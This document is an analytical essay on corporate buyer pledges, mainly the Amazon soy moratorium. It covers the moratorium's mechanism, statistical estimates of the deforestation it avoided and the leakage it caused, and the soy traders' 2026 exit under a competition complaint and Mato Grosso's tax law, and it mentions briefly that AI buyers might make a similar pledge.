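# Corporate buyer pledges on deforestation and renewable energy, and whether AI buyers could make one on safety

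## How buyers' pledges are meant to change suppliers

A buyers' pledge is a public promise by one or more companies to buy only from suppliers that meet a stated condition. Like a boycott, it is a form of demand-side pressure, which means any attempt to change a supplier's conduct through its buyers. Buyers turn to pledges mostly where the law in the supplier's country is weak or permits the conduct they object to.

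The best-known pledges concern forests. In 2006, under pressure from Greenpeace, the main traders of Brazilian soy agreed to stop buying soy grown on newly cleared Amazon land. In 2010 the Consumer Goods Forum, an association of large manufacturers and retailers, set its members the goal of zero net deforestation by 2020 in palm oil, soy, wood and cattle. By 2014, 57 transnational companies had signed the New York Declaration on Forests, which had a similar aim (Jopke and Schoneveld 2018, *Corporate commitments to zero deforestation*). In these zero-deforestation commitments, a company promises not to produce or buy goods grown on land cleared of forest, usually after a cut-off date. RE100 is a similar pledge for electricity, whose member companies promise to use only renewable power. Companies now also buy AI systems, and whether they could use a pledge to make AI developers more careful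 depends a good deal on how the older pledges affected suppliers.

### From the brand to the farm

Suppose a farmer clears forest to plant soy. Shoppers in Europe have never heard of him and have no way to avoid his crop. He sells it to a trader, a company that buys crops from growers or mills and sells them to manufacturers and exporters. The soy is made into chicken feed, and a restaurant chain sells the chicken under a well-known brand.

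Campaigners work backwards along the supply chain, starting with a company that sells to the public. They publish evidence linking the company to forest clearing, so that it faces embarrassment, lost customers or questions from investors. The company can do little about a farm it has never dealt with, but it can tell its supplier that it will buy elsewhere unless the clearing stops. If enough of a trader's customers make the same demand, the trader has a reason to refuse crops from cleared land. The farmer then learns that he may lose his buyer if he clears more forest. The pressure works through a credible threat of lost sales at each step, so nobody needs legal power over the farmer.

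Greenpeace's soy campaign followed this pattern. Greenpeace chose McDonald's for its brand and wanted it to press Cargill, its supplier and one of the largest grain traders in the world. McDonald's own purchases were too small to matter much, since its supply chain accounted for less than 0.5% of soy purchases from Brazil, according to the case study *The Amazon Soy Moratorium*. The palm oil campaign Forest Heroes also used big American brands as leverage on the traders, according to Resource Media (2016), while its organizers met privately with executives at Wilmar, the trader they most wanted to influence.

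Campaigners prefer to target brands rather than producers because a company whose value lies partly in its name will pay to protect that name, whereas a soy farm or palm plantation sells a commodity that looks like everyone else's. *Market Movements* (O'Rourke, 2005) describes the early years of this method in the paper, shoe and computer industries. Advocacy groups spread damaging information about the leading brands, and favorable information about better products to build a market for them.

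The other reason for not starting with producers is that there are so many of them. Brazil's 2017 farm census recorded about 236,000 soy farms, yet five trading companies handle roughly 60% of the country's soy exports, as the economist Oberthür notes in *Making a Difference*. Indonesia's palm oil supply chain also has fewer companies further along it. Stigler, Grabs and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-deforestation commitments in Indonesia’s palm oil sector achieve high compliance*, counted 2,644 concessions (areas allocated to companies for planting), 1,222 mills, and 75 refineries held by 32 company groups. The conservation organization WWF uses such figures to argue for working with companies. Its *Frequently asked questions* compared 1.5 billion producers and more than 7 billion consumers with the roughly 300 to 500 companies that dominate 70 to 80% of the trade in each of 15 commodities.

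Where a supply chain narrows to a few traders, a campaigner has far fewer people to persuade, and once these companies agree, growers have few other places to sell. This lack of other buyers gives the threat of lost sales its force. It also makes traders the most important link in the chain, and for that reason Grabs and Carodenuto (2021) argue in *Traders as sustainability governance actors in global food supply chains* that researchers have paid too little attention to traders.

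### Where the threat can weaken

Jopke and Schoneveld examined the commitments of 50 influential companies and doubted that pledges would pass automatically from brands to growers, as they are meant to. Only half of the companies had committed to tracing their goods back to the plantation, and a trader cannot penalize a farm without knowing which goods came from it. Most companies also relied on their suppliers to report truthfully.

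How much of a supplier's crop buyers refuse matters as much as whether they can trace it. Suppose a grower farms 1,000 hectares and is considering clearing 100 more. If her buyers refuse only the crop from the new land, she can sell that crop to a buyer without a pledge and keep selling the rest to her existing buyers. If they refuse everything she grows, she risks the income from 1,000 hectares to gain 100 more. Almost three-quarters of the 50 companies had not asked their suppliers for a company-wide commitment, so those suppliers faced only the weaker threat.

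Trading relationships also change quickly. Stigler and colleagues found only a 47% chance that a link between an Indonesian refining company and a mill would last from one year to the next. This turnover could weaken a pledge, since a mill that loses one customer may be used to finding others. It could also extend the pledge's reach, because a grower with no pledged customer today may want one next year and avoid clearing forest in the meantime. It is hard to tell from trade records alone which happens more often.

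### Coverage, compliance, additionality and leakage

Coverage is the share of a market's sales that goes to buyers bound by the pledge. If it is low, suppliers can ignore the pledge's condition and sell to other buyers. Estimates of coverage also depend on which companies in the supply chain one checks for a pledge. Among the Indonesian concessions that Stigler and colleagues could link to a company, 46% supplied a mill whose owner had a zero-deforestation commitment, but 86% supplied mills that sold mainly to refiners with one.

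Compliance is the degree to which the suppliers of pledged buyers meet the condition. Companies usually report this measure. It is also what they promised, so a company with full compliance has kept its pledge.

Additionality is the change in supplier conduct that would not have happened without the pledge. It is much harder to establish than compliance, because it requires a comparison with what suppliers would have done otherwise. A supplier that never intended to clear forest complies fully with a zero-deforestation commitment without changing its conduct.

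Leakage is harm that moves to places, products or buyers outside the pledge. For example, a grower may sell the crop that meets the pledge to pledged buyers and sell her other crop elsewhere. Jopke and Schoneveld describe another example from Indonesia and Cameroon. Companies there sold or gave back the forested parts of their concessions, which left their own land in compliance, but local communities or less careful producers then cleared the forest.

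### How full compliance can change nothing

A hypothetical example shows why compliance and additionality can differ. Suppose some palm growers sell to buyers with a pledge and others to buyers without one. Before the pledge, both groups clear 8% of their remaining forest each year. Some years later, the pledged growers clear 1% a year, all of it young scrub that the pledge allows them to clear, so they comply fully. On 10,000 hectares of forest, annual clearing has dropped from 800 hectares to 100, and a company could truthfully publish that figure.

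But growers with no pledge have also gone from 8% to 1%, so the pledged growers would most likely have stopped anyway. Perhaps the price of palm oil fell, or the government tightened its rules.

If the pledged growers' clearing rate still falls from 8% to 1%, but the other growers' rate falls only from 8% to 5%, then something lowered clearing everywhere by 3 percentage points. The pledged growers cut theirs by 7 points, so the pledge's estimated effect is the remaining 4 points, or 400 hectares a year on 10,000 hectares of forest.

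This calculation is a difference-in-differences: an estimate that subtracts the change in an unaffected group from the change in the affected group. Written out, it is

effect = (pledged after − pledged before) − (others after − others before).

| Invented case | Pledged growers | Other growers | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups fall equally | 8% to 1% (−7) | 8% to 1% (−7) | 0 points |
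| Pledged growers fall further | 8% to 1% (−7) | 8% to 5% (−3) | −4 points |
| Other growers start higher | 8% to 1% (−7) | 10% to 3% (−7) | 0 points |

In the last row, the pledged growers clear 1% and the others 3%, but the same 2-point gap existed before anyone made a pledge. Comparing the two groups only at the end would make that gap look like an effect of the pledge.

The method depends on the assumption that, without the pledge, both groups' deforestation rates would have changed by the same amount, even if they started at different levels. In the middle row, the method uses the 3-point fall among the other growers to estimate how much the pledged growers' rate would have fallen anyway, and nobody can observe whether that estimate is right. Suppose pledged buyers had picked growers who were running out of forest they could profitably clear, and whose rate would have dropped to 2% regardless.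 The pledge would then have lowered the rate by only 1 point, but the method would still give an estimate of 4. Researchers usually check whether the two groups' rates moved together in the years before the pledge. It is reassuring if they did, but it doesn't prove that they would have kept doing so afterwards without the pledge.

The comparison also goes wrong if the pledge affects growers outside it. Leakage makes a pledge look better than it is. Suppose each group has 10,000 hectares of forest, and without the pledge both would have cut their annual clearing from 8% to 4%, for a total of 800 hectares a year. With the pledge, the pledged growers fall to 1%, but some of the demand for new land moves to the others, who fall only to 5%. Total clearing is 600 hectares, a saving of 200. The method subtracts the others' fall of 3 percentage points from the pledged growers' fall of 7, which puts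 the saving at 4% of 10,000 hectares, or 400. The opposite error occurs if growers outside the pledge clear less for fear of losing future customers, since their restraint is then counted as something that would have happened anyway.

### Two results from real supply chains

Stigler and colleagues ran this calculation on Indonesian palm oil, and their main result closely resembles the first row of the table. They compared average clearing in 2001–2012 with 2018–2020, by which time companies were carrying out their commitments. In 328 concessions linked to a mill owner with a commitment, annual clearing fell from 7.10% to 0.48% of remaining forest. In 164 concessions linked to a mill owner without one, it fell from 7.12% to 0.62%. The difference-in-differences is −0.12 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.67. This is not statistically distinguishable from zero, but an effect of about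 a point in either direction is also consistent with the data. A statistical test showed no sign that clearing trends in the two groups differed before 2012.

That comparison groups concessions by who owned the mill. A buyers' pledge in the strict sense works through purchases, and the evidence on purchases is thinner. When the researchers sorted concessions by the refiners that bought from their mills, 204 fell under a commitment and only 27 did not, and the two groups had not followed parallel trends beforehand. The researchers advise caution about this version of the analysis. High coverage ought to make a pledge stronger, but it also leaves very few uncovered suppliers for comparison.

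Oberthür tested an earlier step in the mechanism, whether public pressure on a named trader affects deforestation where it buys. He matched 169 deforestation campaigns against 36 companies to 3,520 Brazilian municipalities that exported soy or beef. He then calculated the share of each municipality's 2011 exports that went through companies campaigners later targeted. He kept the shares fixed at 2011 levels so that companies' later changes of supplier could not distort them. Municipalities with stronger links to the targeted companies later lost less forest and savanna, and he estimates the total avoided loss at about 19% of the loss recorded in the sample. Campaigns against the same companies on unrelated subjects, such as safety in meat plants, had no such effect, which makes general bad publicity a less likely explanation.

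The 19% estimate is less certain than it looks. When Oberthür reshuffled the campaigns among companies at random, the real result stood out only marginally (p = 0.062), which he attributes to the small number of targeted companies. The benefit was concentrated in the Amazon, and he could detect none in the Cerrado, the savanna to its south and east. Pasture grew in the Atlantic forest region, which was cleared long ago, and he reads this as a sign that companies moved their purchases there. He also held existing zero-deforestation commitments constant, so the estimate measures the effect of the threat and gives little evidence on whether a signed promise adds to it. Still, the study is decent evidence that pressure on branded companies can change what happens on farms several sales away.

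Judging a pledge on soy, palm oil or electricity requires knowing which supplier's conduct is at issue, what the buyers asked that supplier to do, and what it did. The supplier may not be the company that signed. Soy traders signed the 2006 agreement, but farmers decide whether to clear forest. What buyers ask for also matters, because a buyer may be satisfied if the supplier publishes a policy, discloses the locations of its farms or stops clearing land.

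## The Amazon soy moratorium: how it worked and what it achieved

In the early 2000s, soy farming was spreading quickly into the Brazilian Amazon. Butler (2006), in *Greenpeace accuses McDonald's of destroying the Amazon rainforest*, attributed the boom to high prices and a new soybean variety that thrives in a rainforest climate. In one year, soy spread into more than 1,600 square kilometers of recently cleared forest, according to UC Santa Barbara's *Success in the Amazon*.

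Greenpeace began investigating the soy industry in 2004. Its April 2006 report, *Eating up the Amazon*, said that three American traders, Archer Daniels Midland (ADM), Bunge and Cargill, provided about 60% of the financing for Brazilian soy. Many farmers therefore depended on these companies for credit as well as sales.

The report also traced the soy to Europe, where it fed chickens. Sun Valley produced half of the chicken that McDonald's used there. Greenpeace had asked McDonald's three months earlier to account for its chicken feed. According to Greenpeace, the company did not deny at a meeting shortly before publication that the birds ate Amazon soy.

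Most of the soy exported through the Amazon port of Santarém went to Europe. Of the 787,000 tonnes that left the port in 2005, 52% went to the Netherlands and 31% to the United Kingdom, according to a Greenpeace release in GMWatch's *Greenpeace stops huge consignment of Amazon soya entering Europe* (2006). Spain and France took most of the rest. Santarém's exports were equal to only roughly a sixth of the 4.9 million tonnes that the whole Amazon produced in 2006.

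Cargill (2006) replied that soy occupied less than 0.6% of the land in the Amazon biome, the rainforest region itself, and that most of it grew on the edges. This was a fair point about existing fields, but Greenpeace was objecting to new ones, many of which farmers were creating by clearing forest.

McDonald's soon changed sides. It worked with other European food retailers and Greenpeace on a plan for deforestation-free soy, and the retailers' combined buying power put pressure on Cargill, ADM, Bunge, Dreyfus and the Brazilian trader Amaggi, according to Greenpeace's *Victory as fast food giant pledges to help protect the Amazon*. IEMA's *Soya traders agree to a moratorium on Amazon deforestation following customer pressure* (2006) describes the alliance the same way.

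On 24 July 2006, less than four months after the report came out, the two associations representing Brazil's soy processors and grain exporters announced a two-year moratorium on their members buying soy from newly cleared land in the Amazon. Farmers would also have to prove that their farms were legal, according to a Greenpeace fact sheet from the time, *Atempause für den brasilianischen Regenwald*.

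The traders renewed this temporary measure every year or two. By 2014 the industry planned to let it lapse in May 2016, arguing that Brazil's environmental law would be strong enough by then. Gibbs, Rausch and colleagues (2015), in *Brazil’s Soy Moratorium*, argued that full enforcement of that law was probably still years away. In 2016 the parties agreed to continue indefinitely, until they judged wider governance good enough. The moratorium lasted another decade, until most traders withdrew in early 2026.

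### The rules and the blacklist

The signatories promised not to buy or finance soy grown on Amazon biome land cleared after a cut-off date. The date was originally the day of the announcement, but the parties later moved it to 22 July 2008 to match a date in Brazil's revised Forest Code of 2012, which sets how much forest landowners must keep. The change made the moratorium easier to reconcile with the law, but it allowed soy from land that farmers had cleared of forest in the two years between the dates.

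A soy working group of traders, campaign groups and government agencies ran the system. Its members included Greenpeace and WWF, which had campaigned against the trade. Every year the group commissioned maps of where soy was growing in the Amazon and compared them with PRODES, the government's satellite record of deforestation. If soy appeared on land cleared after the cut-off date, the group used a public register of rural properties to identify the farm's owner. It also made field visits, and then listed the farms that had broken the rule.

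Traders had to check that list before they bought, and independent auditors reviewed their suppliers each year, according to AP. Traders did not need to trace their own soy through the supply chain, which would have been slow and expensive.

The group monitored only municipalities with more than 5,000 hectares of soy and only clearings larger than 25 hectares, according to *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium*, Rausch's 2021 case study for WWF. Even so, the monitoring covered 98% of the region's soy area in the 2018/19 season. Gibbs and colleagues wanted the group to monitor small clearings as well, and to include indigenous lands and rural settlements, where soy was spreading.

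If a farmer broke the rule on even part of his land, the signatories could refuse to buy any of his soy. But the rule applied only to soy, so he could clear land for cattle or maize and still sell his soy to the same traders.

The signatories bought about 90% of the soy grown in the Amazon, so a farmer on the list had few other buyers. Ziegert and Sotirov, in *Regulatory politics and hybrid governance*, describe the result as a state-like ban, created by private companies, that went further than national law. The Forest Code generally requires landowners in the Amazon to keep 80% of a property as forest but lets them clear the remaining 20%. Under the moratorium, signatories also refused soy from that 20% if the land had been cleared recently, and growers objected to this from early on.

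### Why farmers could comply cheaply

The moratorium still left farmers plenty of land to plant. In *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium*, Rausch, Reis and colleagues (2026) estimate that 9.7 to 15 million hectares of land suitable for soy had been cleared before July 2008. Gibbs and colleagues calculated in 2015 that this cleared land covered more than six times the area then planted with soy. Much of it was cattle pasture, so farmers could expand by buying or renting old pasture and ploughing it.

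The Amazon's soy area more than tripled under the moratorium, and output rose from 4.9 million tonnes in 2006 to 17.2 million in 2019, according to the Bren School's *Decade-long Amazon Soy Moratorium in Brazil reduced deforestation*. In 2024, soy farmers could still have planted another 1.7 million hectares on their own farms, an increase of nearly 20%, without clearing any forest.

The moratorium also took away little that the law allowed established soy farmers to do. Most soy farms already had less forest than the Forest Code required, and Rausch and colleagues found that owners of the Amazon's soy farms could still legally clear only about 60,000 hectares, less than 1% of the soy area. About 739,000 hectares of other land suitable for soy had been legally cleared since 2008, but the moratorium kept soy grown there out of the signatories' supply. According to an earlier manuscript of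 the same paper, *The Rise and Fall of Brazil’s Soy Moratorium*, under 20,000 hectares of that land was on farms that grew soy. The moratorium therefore mainly hurt people who had cleared land outside existing soy farms and hoped to grow soy on it or sell it to someone who would.

The moratorium could also have hurt farmers by lowering prices. If 90% of buyers follow one rule, they might find it easier to pay less, and critics accused the traders of acting as a cartel. Rausch and colleagues checked this with official statistics, dividing the value of each municipality's soy by its quantity to get the average price farmers received. They compared municipalities within 300 kilometers of the border between the Amazon and the Cerrado savanna, where the moratorium did not apply. Prices on the two sides were very similar, both before and during the moratorium.

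This is good evidence that the typical farmer lost nothing on price, but the researchers go too far in treating it as a sign that traders did not fix prices. Large traders buy on both sides of the border, and an agreement among them could have lowered prices in both places. A municipal average also hides differences between farms. Blacklisted farms may have been paid less and others more, and the researchers acknowledge that their data cannot rule this out.

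Some evidence, however, points against a squeeze on farmers. The number of signatory companies buying in a typical Amazon municipality rose during the moratorium, while the number of other buyers stayed about the same, so farmers with eligible soy had more companies competing for it. A Greenpeace Brazil staff member co-wrote the paper, WWF-Switzerland helped to fund the work, and WWF-Brazil and Greenpeace Brazil have both intervened in court to defend the moratorium.

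### What happened to new soy fields

Gibbs and colleagues used satellite maps to sort each year's soy expansion into land that had recently been forest and land cleared earlier. In the two years before the moratorium, nearly 30% of the expansion in the Amazon came directly from forest. By 2014 the share had fallen to about 1%, although farmers had added 1.3 million hectares of soy in the meantime.

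The Cerrado did not change in the same way. From 2007 to 2013, 11% to 23% of each year's soy expansion there replaced native vegetation. In the eastern Cerrado, the newest farming frontier, the share over those years was nearly 40%.

So farmers mostly complied. The working group itself found only 64,316 hectares of soy planted in breach of the rule by 2018, or 1.4% of the soy grown in the Amazon. But these figures are a poor measure of how much forest the rule saved. A rancher could sell his pasture to a soy farmer and clear forest elsewhere for his cattle. The soy farmer and the trader would both have kept to the rule, but the same amount of forest would have been lost. Deforestation was also falling across the region for other reasons.

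### How much forest it saved

In *Brazil’s Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation* (2020), Heilmayr, Rausch and colleagues tried to measure how much forest the moratorium saved. They laid a grid of points two kilometers apart over a broad band on both sides of the Amazon–Cerrado border and used satellite data to see whether and when each forested point lost its trees between 2002 and 2016.

The simplest way to estimate the moratorium's effect would be a difference-in-differences. On Amazon land suitable for soy, people cleared 3.2% of the forest per year before the moratorium and 1.1% per year afterwards. On similar land in the nearby Cerrado, the rate fell from 2.7% to about 1.3%, so the Amazon rate fell by about 0.7 percentage points more. But other things could have changed in the Amazon after 2006. If policing became stricter there, for example, the 0.7 points would include its effect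 as well as the moratorium's.

The researchers therefore added a third comparison. The moratorium dealt only with soy, so it should have had little effect on land where soy grows badly. If clearing on that land also fell by more in the Amazon than in the Cerrado, the extra fall must have had another cause, and the researchers could subtract it. They call this a triple-differences model:

effect = (Amazon change − Cerrado change on soy land) − (Amazon change − Cerrado change on other land).

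Their regressions gave these results, in percentage points of forest cleared each year:

| Land compared | Additional change after 2006 |
|---|---|
| Soy land: Amazon against Cerrado | −0.70 |
| Other land: Amazon against Cerrado | −0.13 (not significant) |
| Amazon: soy land against other land | −0.98 |
| Cerrado: soy land against other land | −0.42 |
| All comparisons combined | −0.66 |

The fall of 0.42 points in the Cerrado shows why the third comparison was useful. Clearing on soy land fell by more than on other land even where there was no moratorium. Soy prices had dropped, and tighter law enforcement may have affected large soy farmers more than ranchers. Anyone who looked only at the Amazon would have credited the moratorium with 0.98 points, but part of that would have happened anyway. (Simple subtraction of the other results gives about 0.57. The combined estimate is a little larger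 because the regression also takes account of local conditions and of changes in each state from year to year.)

Over the ten years to 2016, an effect of 0.66 points a year comes to about 18,000 square kilometers, or 1.8 million hectares, of forest. Heilmayr and colleagues estimate that deforestation on soy-suitable land was 35% lower than it would have been without the moratorium. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 9,000 to 27,000 square kilometers for the area and 19% to 51% for the percentage reduction.

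The moratorium was responsible for a quarter of the total decline in clearing on this land. The annual rate fell by 2.6 percentage points between 2002 and 2016, and the moratorium accounted for 0.66 points of that. The 35% figure is higher because it compares the saving with the clearing that would have happened without the moratorium, and other forces had already greatly reduced that rate.

An estimate of 18,000 square kilometers is plausible even for a rule about one crop. Soy had spread into 1,600 square kilometers of recently cleared forest in a single year before the campaign, and ten years at that pace would have come to 16,000. That was a boom year, so the pace might well have slowed without the moratorium. But the estimate also includes forest that nobody would have planted with soy straight away. Ranchers and speculators sometimes clear land because they expect to sell it to a soy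 farmer later, and the moratorium made newly cleared land worth less to such a buyer.

The design has two further strengths. Clearing rates in the Amazon and the Cerrado moved in parallel before 2006. The agreement also came as a surprise, and the data show no rush to clear forest ahead of it that would have exaggerated the later fall.

### The moratorium or the Brazilian state

The main rival explanation is that Brazilian government policy caused most of the decline in deforestation. In 2004 the government launched a national plan against Amazon deforestation, with more protected areas, better satellite monitoring and heavier penalties. It later cut off credit to farmers who broke forest rules and published a blacklist of the municipalities with the worst deforestation. Annual clearing in the Brazilian Amazon fell by 84% between 2004 and 2012, from 27,800 to 4,500 square kilometers, and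 the decline began before the traders signed the moratorium. Earlier research that Heilmayr and colleagues cite found that public policies cut deforestation by 54%.

The triple-differences model partly separates the moratorium's effect from that of government policy. Many of the government's measures applied throughout the Legal Amazon, an administrative area that includes part of the Cerrado. The main comparison uses only land inside that area, so a national measure that affected both sides of the biome border equally does not change the estimate. The researchers also estimated the effect of the 2004 plan separately, and found that clearing across the Legal Amazon fell by about 0.46 percentage points a year after it. Clearing fell further on soy land in the Amazon biome after 2006. The moratorium's effect remained when the researchers accounted for public monitoring, the credit rules and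 the municipal blacklist.

The model's estimate could still reflect government enforcement rather than the moratorium if inspectors concentrated on the rainforest and, within it, on big soy farms. Clearing would then have fallen most on the land where the moratorium applied. The researchers think enforcement probably did focus on the Amazon biome, and suggest it may have affected soy producers more than ranchers. Their checks on particular policies make enforcement less likely to explain the whole result, but do not rule that out.

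Farmers' conduct also suggests that the moratorium, more than fear of the government, kept soy off newly cleared land. Gibbs and colleagues studied soy farms in Mato Grosso, the state that grew 85% of the Amazon's soy. At least 627 of them cleared forest illegally during the moratorium, but traders had excluded only 115 for breaking it. If fear of the government had kept farmers from planting soy on new clearings, it should have stopped more of them from clearing illegally in the first place. Federal enforcement was also patchy. By May 2014, roughly half of the registered properties with large recent clearings had not received an embargo, an official order to stop farming, even though most of the clearing was illegal.

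Gibbs and colleagues conclude that farmers were about five times as likely to break the law as to break the moratorium. That ratio somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the law was easier to break. Only 2% of the soy farms they mapped in Mato Grosso still had as much forest as the law required, so almost any clearing was illegal. Farmers broke the moratorium only if they cleared forest and then planted soy on it.

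The moratorium also needed the government's help. Heilmayr and colleagues divided soy-suitable forest in Mato Grosso and Pará according to whether the working group monitored it and whether the land was in the public property register. They then estimated the moratorium's effect in each group:

| Where the moratorium applied | Change in annual clearing (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| No monitoring, no registration | −0.16 (not significant) |
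| Registration only | −1.15 |
| Monitoring only | −1.14 |
| Monitoring and registration | −1.53 |

The traders' threat to refuse soy had no measurable effect where nobody could detect a violation or link it to a farmer. Registration with the government also had no measurable effect where the moratorium did not apply. Traders used the government's register and satellites to identify which farmers to refuse, and the threat of refusal gave farmers a reason to avoid violations.

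These comparisons are weaker evidence than the main result, because monitoring wasn't assigned at random. The working group chose municipalities with plenty of soy, where farmers had the most to lose if traders stopped buying. Some of the difference between monitored and unmonitored land could therefore reflect how much soy mattered locally. Still, a blacklist probably couldn't work without some way to identify who belonged on it.

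Later events also showed how much forest protection depended on the government. Between 2012 and 2019, annual deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon doubled to 9,800 square kilometers while the moratorium remained in force. Less than 2% of the region's soy broke the rule in 2018/19, so soy traders were keeping their promise. Others, many of them ranchers, were doing most of the clearing, and separate pledges by meat companies did not stop it. When the 2020 results came out, some observers doubted that the ban would protect the rainforest in the long term, according to Mongabay's *Soy moratorium averted New Jersey-size loss of Amazon rainforest* (2020).

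### Illegal clearing on soy farms

The 627 farms in Mato Grosso were part of a wider pattern. Using later maps of the whole Amazon biome, Rausch and colleagues identified 20,226 properties that grew soy. On 4,783 of them (23%), forest had been cleared after July 2008 even though the property had less than the required 80% forest cover, so the clearing was probably illegal. Most of these farms could still sell to signatories because they had not planted soy on the cleared land.

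A European buyer might reasonably feel misled by this. Her supplier's soy came from old farmland, as promised, but the same farmer may have been clearing forest a few fields away. The moratorium might even have increased this clearing, if farmers moved cattle or maize onto newly deforested land to make room for soy.

Heilmayr and colleagues tested for this. On properties with soy-suitable land, clearing in the Amazon fell by 0.48 percentage points a year more than on similar properties in the Cerrado. On land that had not become soy fields by 2017, clearing had not risen relative to the Cerrado. The result was the same for farms that were already growing soy in 2000. So it appears that the moratorium did not cause the illegal clearing but failed to prevent it. Farmers still had reasons to clear land for other uses, and the working group had no rule against it.

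### How much clearing moved elsewhere

Leakage off the farm is harder to measure. A farmer who can no longer plant soy on new clearings in the Amazon might move to the neighboring Cerrado. Less directly, soy could become scarcer and more expensive, which might lead somebody hundreds of kilometers away to clear forest to grow more.

Heilmayr and colleagues expected any leakage to show up in the parts of the Cerrado closest to the Amazon, because a farmer who moves would probably stay near his existing business. They found that clearing rose no more on soy-suitable land within 100 kilometers of the border than on land farther away. Clearing also did not rise, relative to the Cerrado, in parts of the Amazon that the working group did not monitor. In Mato Grosso alone, they did find significant leakage into the Cerrado, as an earlier study had, but it disappeared when they included the rest of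 the border.

Comparing land near the border with land far away could not detect leakage that spread thinly through the market. If higher prices led to a little more clearing everywhere in Brazil, both areas would change together and the comparison would show no difference.

In *Leakage does not fully offset soy supply-chain efforts to reduce deforestation*, Villoria, Garrett and colleagues (2022) used a computer model of the world economy in which farmers in each region choose how to use their land according to prices, and countries trade with one another. They first simulated 2011 to 2016 without any restrictions on clearing in Brazil. They then reran the model, blocking the conversion of forest to farmland in every Amazon municipality where moratorium signatories bought at least 75% of the soy exports.

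In the second run, farmland became scarcer, so it was worth more, and people outside the restricted municipalities cleared more forest. The researchers define the leakage rate as the increase in clearing outside the restricted area divided by the reduction inside it. The results were as follows:

| Simulated effect of the moratorium, 2011–2016 | Hectares |
|---|---|
| Clearing avoided in restricted municipalities | 409,000 |
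| Lost to extra clearing elsewhere in Brazil (53%) | about 215,000 |
| Lost to extra clearing abroad (about 3%) | about 13,000 |
| Net forest saved worldwide | 180,000 |

Leakage within Brazil was high because the moratorium covered so little of the country. Only 10% of Brazil's forest lay in municipalities where signatories bought at least 75% of the soy exports. Leakage abroad was low because Brazil competes mainly with the United States to supply China, which buys most of the world's exported soy. In the model, American farmers made up much of the shortfall by planting more soy on existing farmland. The researchers warn that leakage abroad might not be as low for palm oil, because it grows mostly in climates that also support tropical forest.

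The researchers assumed that clearing for farmland stopped in the restricted municipalities, so their model is not evidence that the moratorium worked. Their leakage estimate also depends on the 75% threshold and on estimates of how farmers respond to prices, but the net saving stayed positive at every threshold the researchers tried. Their estimate of clearing avoided, about 82,000 hectares a year, is close to the lower end of the range that Heilmayr and colleagues had estimated from satellite data.

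If a similar proportion of Heilmayr's 1.8 million hectares had leaked, the net saving over the moratorium's first decade would have been about 800,000 hectares. This is a rough calculation, because the two groups studied different years and areas, and Heilmayr and colleagues found little sign of leakage nearby.

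## Why the soy traders left the moratorium in 2026

Soy growers objected to the moratorium for most of its existence, but the traders kept renewing it because their customers wanted it. In 2024 its opponents began to make it expensive for the traders to stay. They complained to Brazil's competition authority that the traders were acting as a cartel, and Mato Grosso, the country's largest soy-producing state, passed a law withdrawing tax benefits from companies that took part. The complaint and the law put pressure on the same few companies that Greenpeace had targeted in 2006.

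### The cartel complaint

The agriculture committee of the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress, took the complaint to the competition authority, CADE. So did the Mato Grosso soy growers' association, Aprosoja-MT, and a national farmers' confederation. The committee's president was a cattle rancher, according to Swissinfo's *Sustainable soy*.

Competition law mostly deals with sellers who agree to raise prices, but buyers can also break it by agreeing on purchase terms. Lefosse's *Soy Moratorium* (2026) explains that the complainants called the moratorium a collective boycott because competing traders had together imposed conditions stricter than the Forest Code. A trader that adopted the same rule on its own would have been much harder to accuse.

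Nearly all the traders applied the same rule, which made the moratorium work but also left it open to this charge. Any joint pledge by competing companies, including one by AI buyers, could face a similar complaint.

CADE's investigators also thought the agreement harmed Brazil's soy exports. Exports rose from almost 83 million tonnes in 2020 to about 98.8 million in 2024. They might have risen further without the moratorium, but the figures show no obvious harm.

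In August 2025 CADE's investigative branch opened proceedings against about 30 companies, the soy processors' association, Abiove, and the grain exporters' association, Anec. Before deciding whether they had broken the law, it ordered them to suspend the moratorium immediately or pay R$250,000 a day. The order also required the soy working group to stop auditing purchases, stop publishing reports and take its documents off its website, which would have removed the monitoring the blacklist depended on.

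A federal court blocked the order within days. On 30 September CADE's tribunal, which hears appeals against the investigators' decisions, postponed the suspension of the moratorium until 1 January 2026.

On 5 November Flávio Dino, the Supreme Court justice in charge of a separate case on Mato Grosso's tax law, froze the CADE proceedings and all related lawsuits until the Court had ruled. He warned in his order, *Tutela Provisória Incidental na Ação Direta de Inconstitucionalidade 7.774 Mato Grosso* (2025), that conflicting decisions could cause legal turmoil in disputes worth billions of reais. *End of soy moratorium could add 1.4m hectares to Amazon deforestation* (Bouças, 2026) reports that one of the frozen suits sought more than R$1 billion in compensation from the traders. So when the traders left, CADE could not punish them for staying in the moratorium, though it might have been able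 to later.

### The tax law

Mato Grosso's Law 12.709 of 2024 denies tax incentives and grants of public land to agricultural companies that take on environmental commitments beyond what Brazilian law requires. The law doesn't forbid these commitments, so a trader could stay in the moratorium if it was willing to pay more tax than its competitors.

Four political parties challenged the law in the Supreme Court, and Abiove became a party to the case. Justice Dino first suspended the law, then let the tax provision take effect on 1 January 2026. He reasoned that a private agreement could not bind the government, so the state could choose its own criteria for tax incentives. Justice Toffoli later quoted this passage.

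The best-known estimate of the benefit at stake is R$4 billion a year (about $744 million) for all the companies in the agreement. Lucas Beber, the president of Aprosoja-MT, gave AP this figure and said he was citing state estimates. Neither he nor the state was neutral, and a high figure made the threat look more serious. Repórter Brasil (2026) also puts the incentives in the billions but gives no more exact number.

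Even half of Beber's figure would have been large compared with the trade that the moratorium prevented. In the 2022/23 season the working group blocked 2,000 properties with 250,000 hectares of soy that broke the rule, according to *End of the Soy Moratorium puts 13 million hectares in the Amazon* (Rajão, Valdiones and colleagues, 2026). A benefit of R$4 billion would come to R$16,000, or about $3,000, for each blocked hectare. A hectare yields roughly three and a half tonnes, which sell for around $400 each, so the traders stood to lose a benefit worth about twice as much as the entire crop they were refusing.

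The pressure to stay came from the European customers who had pushed the traders into the moratorium. By the time the traders left, the European Union was buying only 19% of the Amazon's soy, while China was buying 30%, according to Rajão and colleagues. European retailers still wanted deforestation-free soy, but the traders probably expected to keep most of that business by other means.

### Abiove's exit

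On 5 January 2026, four days after the tax provision took effect, Abiove announced that it had begun negotiating its withdrawal. Its members, which include Cargill, Bunge, ADM and Amaggi, handle nearly 45% of Brazil's soy exports, according to Mongabay's *Amazon deforestation may rise 30% as major traders exit historic soy pact* (2026).

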